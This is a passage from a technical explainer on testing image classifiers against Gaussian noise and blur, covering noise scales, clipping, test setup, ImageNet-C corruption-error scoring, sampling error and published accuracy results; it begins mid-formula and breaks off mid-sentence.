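
$$\hat\varepsilon(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\varepsilon_m\,e^{-2\pi i um/N}.$$

When this sum is squared, the products of different draws average to zero because the draws are independent, and only the $N$ squared terms remain. The expected power is therefore $\sigma_n^2$ at every frequency, though in any single noise image the power varies widely from one frequency to the next. Blurring the noise before adding it would leave it Gaussian but not white.

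### One noise field or three

Both ImageNet-C and Dodge and Karam add separate noise to the red, green and blue channels, which covers the picture in coloured specks. One can instead add the same noise array to all three channels, so that pixels become lighter or darker but keep their hue. Roy and colleagues tested both, calling the shared version AWGN and the independent version "colored Gaussian noise". The second name is confusing because coloured noise normally means noise with an uneven spectrum, a difference they point out.

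At equal $\sigma_n$ the shared version disturbs brightness more. Brightness is a weighted sum of the channels, with standard weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, and independent noise partly cancels in the sum. Its standard deviation there is

$$\sigma_n\sqrt{0.299^2+0.587^2+0.114^2}=0.67\,\sigma_n.$$

Independent noise at 0.12 on a 0 to 1 scale thus disturbs brightness about as much as shared noise at 0.08. ImageNet-C uses 0.08 and 0.12 as its first two noise levels, so confusing independent and shared noise can shift a result by one level.

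Greyscale images raise a similar problem when the noise code expects three channels. In *ConwayNet*, a paper on networks with a built-in rule from the Game of Life, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) copied each greyscale image into three channels, added the noise and kept one channel. Averaging the three instead would have cut the noise to 58 per cent of its nominal strength.

### Two scales for the same noise

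Some programs store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and others as fractions from 0 to 1, and papers report $\sigma_n$ on either scale. Multiplying a fractional $\sigma_n$ by 255 converts it to grey levels. The ImageNet-C code, as yamle reproduces it, divides the image by 255, adds the noise, clips the result and multiplies by 255 again, so its noise settings are on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Test | $\sigma_n$ on the 0–1 scale | $\sigma_n$ on the 0–255 scale |
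|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0 to 0.016 | 0 to 4 |
| ImageNet-C code, 32-pixel images | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 10, 15, 20, 23, 26 |
| ImageNet-C code, 64-pixel images | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 | 10, 20, 31, 38, 46 |
| ImageNet-C, large images | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 20, 31, 46, 66, 97 |
| Dodge and Karam | 0.04 to 0.39 | 10 to 100 in steps of 10 |
| Cohen and Gilmore | the five ImageNet-C levels for large images, then 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.20 | the same five levels, then 128, 179, 230 and 306 |

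Dodge and Karam's range is almost the same as ImageNet-C's but starts at half the strength. Zhou and colleagues stop at a $\sigma_n$ of 4, a fifth of ImageNet-C's weakest level. Noise at that level is barely visible, yet they write that all their distortions, including noise, can make CIFAR-10 images difficult to recognise. Either that remark applies mainly to the blurs, or the noise was stronger than the stated scale implies.

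The noise test for 32-pixel images is harder than the ImageNet-C test, if difficulty is measured by the noise that remains after averaging over a given part of the picture. That part contains 49 times as many pixels at a width of 224 as at a width of 32, and averaging divides the standard deviation of independent noise by the square root of the number of pixels. The small image would therefore need a $\sigma_n$ seven times lower to leave the same noise in the average, but its settings are only 2 to 3.8 times lower than those of ImageNet-C.

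Cohen and Gilmore added higher noise levels because no published set of images ran from clean pictures to pure noise. They report that at a noise level of 1.20 the image is close to pure noise and every network approaches chance. Some contrast survives even at that level, since black pixels average about 87 and white ones about 168, with a random spread of about 107 around each. A 10 by 10 block of pixels would still show whether it had been black or white, but few objects in the 28- and 32-pixel images they tested contain uniform blocks of that size.

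### When the scale is wrong

If a program adds noise with $\sigma_n=0.08$ to pixels stored as 0 to 255 and then rounds to the nearest whole number, a value changes only when the noise exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. That is more than six standard deviations and happens about once in 2.4 billion draws. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so nearly every image would be unchanged. Even the strongest setting, 0.38, would alter only 19 per cent of the values, almost all by a single grey level, so any network would appear unaffected by noise.

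The opposite mistake is to add noise with a $\sigma_n$ of 20 to pixels stored as 0 to 1. About 98 per cent of the values then clip to black or white. A white pixel comes out white half the time and a black pixel comes out white 48 per cent of the time, so the classifier gets almost no information about the original image.

Confusing the variance with the standard deviation is harder to notice than a mistake that leaves accuracy unchanged or reduces it to chance, because the images still look plausible. Dodge and Karam give the noise on their Persian cat as a variance of 50, but they give the range of their main test in standard deviations. Reading the 50 as a standard deviation would make the noise about seven times too strong. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes noise made with the ImageNet-C code as having a variance of 0.26. In that code, 0.26 is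 the standard deviation at level 4, so "variance" is probably a slip. Taken literally, it would mean a standard deviation of 0.51, well above that of level 5.

The network's preprocessing introduces a third scale. Most ImageNet networks expect pixel values with the training mean subtracted and the result divided by the training standard deviation, which is about 0.23. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 added after that step amounts to less than 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 5 grey levels. To check for any of these errors, one can add level 1 noise to a uniform mid-grey image, whose pixels should then have a standard deviation of 20 grey levels.

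### What noise adds to the model row

The model row of pixels has a variance of 3,600, and the variance of the difference between two neighbours is 360. The weakest ImageNet-C noise has a variance of $20.4^2=416$, which raises the variance of the row by 12 per cent. But each difference contains the noise of two pixels, so its variance rises to

$$360+2\times416=1{,}192,$$

or 3.3 times the original.

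The noise and the motion blur both change the row's overall variance only slightly, but they greatly change the differences between neighbouring pixels. The noise raises the variance by 12 per cent and increases a typical step from one pixel to the next from 19 grey levels to 35. The 8-pixel motion blur from the previous section lowered the variance by 12 per cent and cut the variance of neighbour differences by 89 per cent.

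The table gives these figures for each of the five levels, before clipping. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is $10\log_{10}(3{,}600/\sigma_n^2)$, where 3,600 is the variance of the image and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise.

| ImageNet-C level | $\sigma_n$ (grey levels) | Change in variance | Neighbour-difference variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +12% | × 3.3 | 9.4 dB |
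| 2 | 31 | +26% | × 6.2 | 5.8 dB |
| 3 | 46 | +59% | × 13 | 2.3 dB |
| 4 | 66 | +122% | × 25 | −0.9 dB |
| 5 | 97 | +261% | × 53 | −4.2 dB |

Each level has a little more than twice the noise variance of the previous level, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about 3.4 decibels per level. Below 0 decibels, the noise varies more than the picture does. The ratio also depends on the photograph. A hazy photograph with a standard deviation of 30 has a ratio 6 decibels lower at every level than one with a standard deviation of 60.

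The factor of 3.3 depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.95 between neighbours. With the shallower one-over-frequency spectrum from the previous section, the difference between neighbours would have a variance of about 2,450 before any noise is added, and the weakest noise would raise it by 34 per cent. That is still nearly three times the relative change in the variance of single pixels. Most photographs probably lie somewhere between the two cases.

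### Flat noise against a falling spectrum

Diffusion models, the main type of image generator, learn to make images by reversing a process that adds white Gaussian noise step by step. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) computed the signal-to-noise ratio of this process at each frequency, dividing the image variance by the noise variance. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was orders of magnitude higher at low frequencies than at high ones throughout the process. Fine detail therefore disappears first, because images have less power at high frequencies.

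Falck and colleagues also tried noise whose spectrum has the same shape as that of the images. It degrades coarse and fine structure at the same rate. White noise therefore destroys fine detail first because its spectrum is flat, while that of the images falls with frequency. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) uses this order to save computation. The generator works on a small image while noise still hides the fine detail, and raises the resolution later.

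*Generate the Forest before the Trees* (2025), a paper on adding detail to coarse climate maps, uses the term "hinge frequency" for the point at which the data's power falls to the level of the noise. Below it the data dominate, and above it the noise does. The model row has the power spectrum

$$P(f)=\frac{3{,}600\,(1-0.95^2)}{1+0.95^2-1.9\cos(2\pi f)},$$

which falls from about 140,000 at frequency zero to 92 at 0.5 cycles per pixel. In the same units, noise has a power of $\sigma_n^2$ at every frequency. The weakest ImageNet-C noise, at 416, overtakes the row at 0.16 cycles per pixel, so it dominates all waves shorter than about 6 pixels. The strongest, at 9,390, dominates all waves shorter than 33 pixels.

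A 256 by 256 picture with the same contrast that obeyed the one-over-frequency-squared law exactly would lose less detail. Its hinge frequency would be about 0.5 at the weakest level, where only the finest detail is at risk, and 0.11 at the strongest, which corresponds to waves 9 pixels long. Fine detail is lost first under either assumption, but how far the loss extends into coarser detail depends on the picture. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) therefore gives each image to be generated a power law with its own slope and height and chooses the noise levels to match. A robustness test applies the same $\sigma_n$ to every photograph, so a smooth sky and a gravel path lose very different shares of their detail.

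The coarse layout of a picture survives even a negative signal-to-noise ratio, but extracting it requires averaging over an area. At the strongest noise level, averaging over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels cuts the noise variance from 9,390 to 147. The image keeps a variance of about 2,780, assuming that the correlation in the model falls with distance along columns in the same way as along rows. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises from −4 to 13 decibels.

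### Clipping

At the higher noise levels, clipping affects a large share of the pixels. At $\sigma_n=0.38$, a mid-grey pixel with the value 0.5 is clipped to pure black or pure white if the noise exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, or 1.32 standard deviations. This happens in 19 per cent of draws.

For a black pixel, clipping removes every negative draw, at any noise level. The positive half remains, and its mean is

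$$\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma_n}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.40\,\sigma_n,$$

where $p$ is the Gaussian density. Black therefore rises to an average of 0.15, or 39 grey levels, at the strongest setting, and to 8 grey levels at the weakest. White falls by the same amounts. The random spread changes too. At the strongest setting it is about 81 grey levels around mid-grey and 56 around black, against a nominal 97. After clipping, the noise no longer has a mean of zero and is no longer independent of the image.

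The clipped image also has less contrast. Differentiating the average clipped value with respect to $x$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{P}(0<x+\varepsilon<1),$$

which is the share of draws that escape clipping. At $\sigma_n=0.38$, two similar shades of mid-grey keep 81 per cent of the difference between them on average, and two shades near black only half. A network's loss at level 5 is thus partly a loss from reduced contrast. Colours fade as well, because each channel clips separately: a pure red of (255, 0, 0) averages about (216, 39, 39).

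Averaging neighbouring pixels cannot undo this shift, because clipping has moved the average itself. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) uses noise measured from a Nexus 6P phone at a high sensitivity setting to show that the mean of the clipped values deviates strongly from the true brightness near black and white. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) traces a purple tint in the dark areas of a well-known set of reference photographs to the same cause. Each reference image was the average of many noisy frames that had been clipped before averaging, which made the dark areas too bright. The camera's colour correction then amplified this error by a different factor in each channel. Averaging the frames before clipping removed the tint.

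Without clipping, the noisy image can contain values below black or above white. A network would accept them, but ordinary image files cannot store them, and the scores would not be comparable with published ones. Cohen and Gilmore also ran a variant that needs no clipping, which blends the image $x$ with uniform random noise $u$ between 0 and 1, as $(1-t)x+tu$. This multiplies the image's contrast by $1-t$ everywhere.

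### Rounding

Rounding to whole grey levels adds an error with a variance of $1/12$, which is negligible beside the variance of 416 in the weakest ImageNet-C noise. This error matters only when $\sigma_n$ is below about one grey level, as in a quarter of the settings that Zhou and colleagues drew. Cohen and Gilmore round down instead of to the nearest level, which darkens the image by half a grey level on average. ImageNet-C also applies light JPEG compression to its published images, which changes the noise slightly.

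Converting pixel values to whole numbers without clipping them first is a far worse error. In many programs, an 8-bit number that exceeds 255 starts again from 0, so 260 becomes 4. At the weakest ImageNet-C level, 38 per cent of pixels with the value 250 would turn almost black, leaving dark specks in the brightest parts of the picture.

### Related kinds of noise

ImageNet-C also includes shot noise, impulse noise and speckle noise. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles. It replaces $x$ with a random count of mean $cx$ divided by $c$, so the variance $x/c$ grows with brightness and black values do not change. Impulse noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich associate with bit errors, sets between 3 and 27 per cent of the values to black or white. Speckle noise adds $x\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so its standard deviation is proportional to brightness.

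ImageNet-C's shot noise is about as strong as its Gaussian noise at mid-grey, but much weaker in dark areas. At mid-grey, before clipping, the standard deviation of shot noise ranges from 0.09 at the weakest level to 0.41 at the strongest, compared with 0.08 to 0.38 for Gaussian noise. Cohen and Gilmore found that even their highest level of shot noise left a black background clean and the object recognisable. An average over noise types therefore combines two types that approach pure noise with shot noise, which does not.

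## Setting up and scoring the test

Blur or noise is only one step of a robustness test, and the other steps can change its strength before the image reaches the network. Two papers that report the same σ may therefore have tested different things. A test usually runs in this order:

1. Freeze the network.
2. Measure its accuracy on the clean images.
3. Resize each photograph and crop it to the network's input size.
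4. Apply the distortion.
5. Clip the pixel values and round them to whole numbers from 0 to 255.
6. Normalise them with the training mean and standard deviation.
7. Classify the image and store the answer.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for each severity and, if the distortion is random, for several random seeds.

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals with a mean and variance stored during training. Freezing such a network requires using these stored values during the test as well as keeping the weights fixed. In training mode, the layers instead compute the mean and variance from the current batch of images. The network then partly adapts to the blur or noise, so its score no longer describes the network as trained.

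Testers should measure clean accuracy with their own code. If the result differs from the published figure by more than a few tenths of a percentage point, the resizing, cropping or normalisation is probably wrong, and the error will affect the distorted images too.

### Why the order matters

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes. If a tester blurs the originals with $\sigma_b=4$ and then shrinks them until the shorter side is 256 pixels, a photograph whose shorter side was 375 pixels has a final blur of 2.7 pixels, while one whose shorter side was 1,500 pixels has a final blur of 0.7 pixels, which is hardly visible.

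Vasiljevic and colleagues avoided this by resizing every photograph to a shorter side of 384 pixels before blurring it. They then rounded the result to 8 bits and resized it again to the scale at which the network would process it. The second resizing changes the blur in proportion:

$$4\times\frac{256}{384}=2.7,\qquad 4\times\frac{512}{384}=5.3.$$

A blur labeled $\sigma_b=4$ is weaker than ImageNet-C's fourth level when the network runs at 256 pixels, and stronger when it runs at 512. Resizing also changes object size, so a difference in accuracy between two scales is not due to blur alone.

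Shrinking an image also weakens noise. Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves $\sigma_n$, which would reduce the noise at ImageNet-C's second severity from 31 grey levels to 15, below the 20 of the weakest severity. But nearest-neighbour resizing at the same scale doesn't weaken the noise, because it keeps one pixel in four unchanged. Enlarging a noisy image by interpolation fills the gaps with averages of neighbouring pixels, so the noise is no longer white.

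A tester who combines blur and noise should blur first, because in a camera the light is already blurred when the sensor adds its noise. In the opposite order, the blur averages out most of the noise. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ pixels divides the standard deviation of white noise by about $2\sqrt\pi\,\sigma_b$, which is 7.1 for $\sigma_b=2$. That blur would reduce the standard deviation of the strongest ImageNet-C noise from 97 grey levels to 14.

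The order of cropping and resizing matters too. A common recipe shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle, which keeps 87.5 per cent of the shorter side. Cutting the same square from a 500 by 375 photograph without shrinking it first keeps only 60 per cent, so objects look larger and may lose parts at the edges. TensorFlow's copy of ImageNet-C had an error in this order, and the release note for version 3.1.0 lists a fix for it and another for the file encoding. The note gives no accuracy figures, so a paper that uses this copy should state the version.

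Rounding the blurred image removes information that a real image file would not contain. A blur of $\sigma_b=2$ reduces the amplitude of a wave at 0.25 cycles per pixel from 10 grey levels to 0.07. Unrounded numbers preserve this faint wave, and a program that knows the kernel can amplify it again. Tests that skip rounding therefore make deblurring methods look far better than they are.

### Stored files and distortions made in memory

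Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, but testers can run the benchmark's code and pass the distorted images to the network without saving them.

Whether the corrupted images are made in memory or read from stored files can change the result a great deal. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared the two methods on two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, one trained normally and the other on images with added Gaussian noise. At the strongest Gaussian noise level, the noise-trained copy classified 57 per cent of the images correctly when the noise was made in memory, but only 10 per cent when the images came from stored files. The table gives top-1 accuracy averaged over the five severities.

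| Distortion and network | Made in memory | Stored files |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ordinary network | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Gaussian noise, noise-trained network | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Defocus blur, ordinary network | 40.3% | 31.1% |
| Defocus blur, noise-trained network | 43.4% | 32.9% |

Training on noise thus gained 27 points by one method and less than 4 by the other. Resizing may have contributed to the drop, which the paper attributes entirely to compression artefacts that people can hardly see. Inception v3 normally takes images 299 pixels wide, while the standard ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide. If the experimenters enlarged the files to fit, this would have smoothed the noise and widened every blur by a third. The loss on defocus blur fits this explanation better than compression, since a blurred image has little fine detail for JPEG to damage.

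*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and motion blur twice each, with "in memory" and "on disk" versions as separate tests. The benchmark's own instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommend the stored files so that every network receives identical images. The stored files are the right choice for comparing a score with published ones, but making the distortion in memory is better for measuring the effect of noise alone.

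### Choosing the levels

Dodge and Karam raised $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_n$ in equal steps, which gives a curve of accuracy against a physical quantity. The curve shows, for example, the blur at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. ImageNet-C's five fixed levels make results comparable across papers but leave gaps. Its weakest Gaussian blur, $\sigma_b=1$, already removes most of the finest contrast, so a network could lose much of its accuracy between the clean image and level 1, and the test would not show at what blur this happened.

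*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaces preselected distortion levels with random settings that cover the full range of visual change a distortion can produce, as measured by an image-quality metric. It reports differences in robustness between networks and people that earlier tests had missed. However, a sweep in physical units is easier to use for someone with a particular camera in mind.

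Every sweep should include a level of zero. With $\sigma_n=0$, or a blur kernel that is a single 1, the distortion code should leave every image unchanged, so the accuracy should equal the clean accuracy exactly. If it doesn't, the code is changing the images in some other way, such as swapping colour channels. A tester who stores the distorted images as JPEGs should store the clean ones the same way, so that the zero level measures the loss from compression.

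Even the strongest distortion should leave the object recognisable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations of images, leaves out ImageNet-C's level 5 because the damage often hides the target object. That seems sensible for Gaussian noise, but the levels were never matched across distortion types, so objects may still be easy to recognise at level 5 of a milder distortion. It is better to test whether people can recognise the objects under each distortion.

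Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, chose levels for a new set of distortions so that accuracy ranged from near-perfect to chance, for people or for a current network. They tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each participant saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. Nobody can choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes that quickly, so the experimenters grouped 285 of them into broad categories such as "dog" and "boat". To score a network on the same task, they averaged its probabilities over the classes in each category, because adding them up would have favoured categories with many classes.

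An image that people cannot recognise may still contain usable information. Li and colleagues checked for this by training a network further (fine-tuning it) on images with the new distortions. Its accuracy on the hardest distortion, which covers the picture with patches from other images, rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent, so much of the original failure was avoidable. But the fine-tuned network probably relied on cues that people don't use, so this check cannot replace a human test.

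### Corruption error

The simplest score is the average accuracy over all levels of one distortion. ImageNet-C uses error rates instead and divides them by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the top-1 error of network $f$ on distortion $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}},$$

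usually given as a percentage. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

An mCE averages a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it is not the percentage of images the network gets wrong. AlexNet's mean error on Gaussian noise is 88.6 per cent, so a CE of 80 on that distortion means that the network gets 71 per cent of the noisy images wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich also publish AlexNet's mean error for Gaussian blur, one of the benchmark's extra distortions, as 78.7 per cent, so a tester can compute a CE for all three distortions. These figures apply only to the benchmark's own levels and image files.

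Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to make easy and hard distortions comparable, but it also gives them different weights. One extra point of mean error adds 1.1 to the CE for Gaussian noise, but 1.8 to the CE for changed brightness, where AlexNet's mean error is only 56.5 per cent. Another baseline would change these weights and could reverse the order of two similar networks, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's statement that any baseline would do is true only for putting scores on a common scale.

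The relative corruption error measures how much a network declines from its own clean error:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, which could mean that the clean error is subtracted only once, but its published results match subtraction at every severity. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has an average error of 70.9 per cent and a CE of 80, and AlexNet has an average error of 88.6 per cent. Their clean errors are 23.9 and 43.5 per cent. Subtracting the clean error at every severity gives $(70.9-23.9)/(88.6-43.5)=1.04$, which matches the published relative CE of 104, whereas subtracting it once would give 83.

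The two scores can give conflicting results. In the following example, the error rates of networks A and B are invented, but AlexNet's are real. The means cover only two distortions to keep the example short.

| | Network A | Network B | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 20% | 35% | 43.5% |
| Mean error, Gaussian noise | 62% | 70% | 88.6% |
| Mean error, motion blur | 58% | 62% | 78.6% |
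| CE, noise and motion blur | 70, 74 | 79, 79 | 100, 100 |
| Mean CE | 72 | 79 | 100 |
| Relative CE, noise and motion blur | 93, 108 | 78, 77 | 100, 100 |
| Mean relative CE | 101 | 77 | 100 |

Network A has the lower mean CE, but network B degrades less. A is the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes on clean, noisy and blurred images alike. Relative CE is useful for finding out whether a network that makes fewer mistakes on distorted images resists distortion better or merely started from a higher accuracy. Taken alone, it can mislead. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time on any image, so its relative CE is zero, which looks like perfect robustness.

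The choice of baseline network also affects how large an improvement appears. In the benchmark's list of results, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, a training method by Lopes and colleagues has an mCE of 74.3 and the standard ResNet-50 has 76.7. But the untreated ResNet-50 in their own experiments scored 80.6, so their method improved the score by 6.3 points, not 2.4.

### What an average hides

If a network's CE on one distortion worsens by 30 points, its mCE worsens by only 2, because mCE averages 15 distortion types. Modest gains on other types can offset this completely. SqueezeNet, a small network designed to save memory, has an mCE of 104.4, so it looks only slightly worse than AlexNet. But its CE on JPEG compression is 134, while its other 14 values lie between 97 and 109.

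Noise training is a more worrying case because average accuracy can favour a network that does worse in fog. In the in-memory tests of *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, it raised Inception v3's average accuracy from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent, even with Gaussian noise left out of the average. But accuracy fell from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent on fog and from 45.2 to 39.0 per cent on reduced contrast.

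Three of the 15 types are also noise, so a method that helps with noise in general improves a fifth of the score. A test of Gaussian blur, white noise and motion blur has only three results per level, so there is little reason to leave any out.

### Sampling error

Accuracy measured on a sample of photographs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of photographs. For 10,000 photographs and an accuracy of 50 per cent this is 0.5 points, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 1 point to either side. With all 50,000 ImageNet validation images it extends about 0.4.

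Distorting each photograph in 15 ways provides less than 15 times as much evidence, because a cat that is hard to recognise at level 2 is usually hard to recognise at level 3 too. To calculate a confidence interval for an average over levels, one should resample whole photographs, each with all its distorted versions.

Subsampling saves time but makes the results for single distortions less precise. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) drew random subsets of 100,000 images at each severity from 19 distortion types. That is ample for an average across types, but each type gets only about 5,300 images per level, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues chose a sample large enough to make a 3-point difference between networks statistically significant. Their set has 4,368 photographs for each distortion and level. With that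 many, the difference between two independent scores of around 50 per cent has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a 3-point difference is nearly three standard errors.

Testing two networks on the same distorted images allows a sharper comparison, since images that both get right or both get wrong tell us nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first network classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

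$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose $n=10{,}000$, $b=600$ and $c=500$. The first network leads by 1 point with a standard error of 0.33, so the lead is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If each network were tested on a separate sample of 10,000 images, with accuracies near 50 per cent, the standard error would be 0.71 and the same lead would be weak evidence of a real difference. This is why step 7 stores every answer and not just the total.

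Random seeds are a smaller source of variation if each image has its own noise. If the noise draw decides the answer for a fifth of 10,000 images, with even odds of being right, and never affects the rest, the score has a standard deviation of 0.22 points across seeds. *SwordBench* uses five seeds for Gaussian noise and shot noise, which would cut this to 0.1 points. Adding seeds does not reduce the error from the choice of photographs. Reusing one noise array for every image is a mistake, because any peculiarity in that array then affects all the answers.

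### Declaring the training data

A score on blurred images means something different if the network was trained on blurred images. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the tested distortions and ask researchers who do it anyway to state this clearly. They allow ordinary augmentation, which means randomly altering training images for variety, and training on other distortions, such as uniform noise.

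Letting networks train on uniform noise is hard to defend, because their filters add up several pixels, and in such sums uniform noise is almost the same as Gaussian noise of equal variance. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried uniform noise in a training method meant to keep predictions stable, and it didn't improve robustness to noise. But the strongest noise they tried had a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale, below the benchmark's weakest level, so their result doesn't show that training on stronger uniform noise would be fair.

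Standard ImageNet training cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes a small one, and enlarges it to the input size. Enlarging softens the crop, much like a slight blur, so a network "trained only on clean images" has usually seen some mild blur even though nobody added a blur kernel. A useful description of the training includes every augmentation, its range of strengths, and whether the researchers used scores on the test distortions to choose between versions of the network. Choosing a version this way fits the network to the test even if it was never trained on those distortions.

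It may be impossible to declare every distortion a network saw in training if its training images were collected from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise and blur. They also measured the similarity of image collections using a distance computed from a network's internal features, where a smaller distance means greater similarity. LAION's distance was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own new distortions. They conclude that CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions, may do well on ImageNet-C because it trained on similar images, not because it generalises better.

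This evidence makes exposure to blurred and noisy images very likely, but it doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from that exposure. Nobody counted these images, and blur on the web is often mild or deliberate, as in a portrait with a soft background. Measuring the effect would require training two networks on the same collection, with the blurred and noisy images removed for one of them.

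Until then, a tester can still report such a network's accuracy at a given blur or noise level, and how far it falls below the network's accuracy on clean images. That may be all a buyer choosing a classifier for a poor camera needs to know, wherever the robustness came from. But the tester cannot claim that the network is robust to distortions absent from its training data. To test that claim, Li and colleagues offer distortions designed to be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They ask researchers not to train on these images except for analysis, but the collection is public, so future web-scale training sets may well include it.

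## How much accuracy networks and people lose

In 2016 Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs: VGG-CNN-S and the Caffe Reference Model (a version of AlexNet), which each have eight layers of trainable weights, VGG-16, which has 16, and GoogLeNet, which has 22. All four lost much of their accuracy at moderate Gaussian blur. Noise had a similar effect, though the two deeper networks lost accuracy more slowly than the shallow ones. At $\sigma_n=90$, close to the strongest ImageNet-C noise, the four networks' average accuracy was less than 20 per cent. Dodge and Karam remark that people still recognise such images easily, but they didn't test any people in that study.

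Compression and reduced contrast did much less harm. JPEG compression mattered only below a quality setting of 10 out of 100, and JPEG2000, a newer format, only when the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell below 30 decibels. This ratio is $20\log_{10}(255/e)$, where $e$ is the root-mean-square error in grey levels, so 30 decibels means a typical error of about 8 grey levels.

The difference between noise and compression is partly due to the strengths that Dodge and Karam chose. Their JPEG2000 images ranged from 40 down to 20 decibels, or errors of 2.6 to 25 grey levels. Their noisy images ranged from 28 down to 8 decibels, so only the two weakest noise settings overlap with the compression test. Even the weakest noise produced a larger error than the JPEG2000 compression that first reduced accuracy. The result is useful for deciding how far to compress photographs for a classifier, but it doesn't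 show that networks tolerate compression better than noise at equal error.

### Blur at different image scales

The table gives the exact top-5 accuracy figures that Vasiljevic and colleagues published for VGG-16 on blurred ImageNet photographs. The blur sizes apply to photographs with a shorter side of 384 pixels, and the column headings give the shorter side after the final resizing.

| Blur | 128 | 256 | 512 | 256 and 512 combined |
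|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| Horizontal motion, 4 pixels | 75.4% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 70.7% | 83.3% | 71.5% | 82.8% |
| Camera shake | 58.9% | 69.0% | 44.8% | 66.7% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 53.3% | 61.0% | 22.5% | 51.4% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma_b=4$ | 56.3% | 62.4% | 19.8% | 49.8% |
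| Gaussian, $\sigma_b=8$ | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.4% | 11.4% |

At a scale of 256, the 8-pixel motion blur lowered VGG-16's accuracy by less than 8 points. Camera shake lowered it by 22 points, probably because its paths are longer and curved, so they blur the picture in more than one direction. Gaussian blur with $\sigma_b=4$ lowered it by 28 points, and doubling $\sigma_b$ to 8 reduced accuracy to 17.4 per cent. The accuracy of ResNet, a newer design, fell in a similar way.

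Enlarging blurred photographs greatly reduced the network's accuracy. With $\sigma_b=4$, accuracy was 62.4 per cent at a scale of 256 and 19.8 per cent at 512, although the photographs were the same and the blur was no wider relative to the objects in them. Object size alone cannot explain the gap, because the network scored about 91 per cent on sharp photographs at both scales. The blur's width in pixels therefore affects accuracy even when the picture contains the same information.

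Shrinking images can help for the same reason. At $\sigma_b=8$, VGG-16's accuracy was 30.2 per cent at a scale of 128 and 17.4 per cent at 256, although shrinking lowered accuracy on sharp photographs by 15 points. The network's developers recommended combining the scales of 256 and 512, which gave the best accuracy on sharp photographs but was 13 points worse than 256 alone at $\sigma_b=4$. Tuning the preprocessing on sharp images can therefore make the classifier worse on blurred ones.

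### Confidence under distortion

A network that makes more mistakes is less dangerous if it also becomes less sure of itself. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the network's class probabilities $p_i$,

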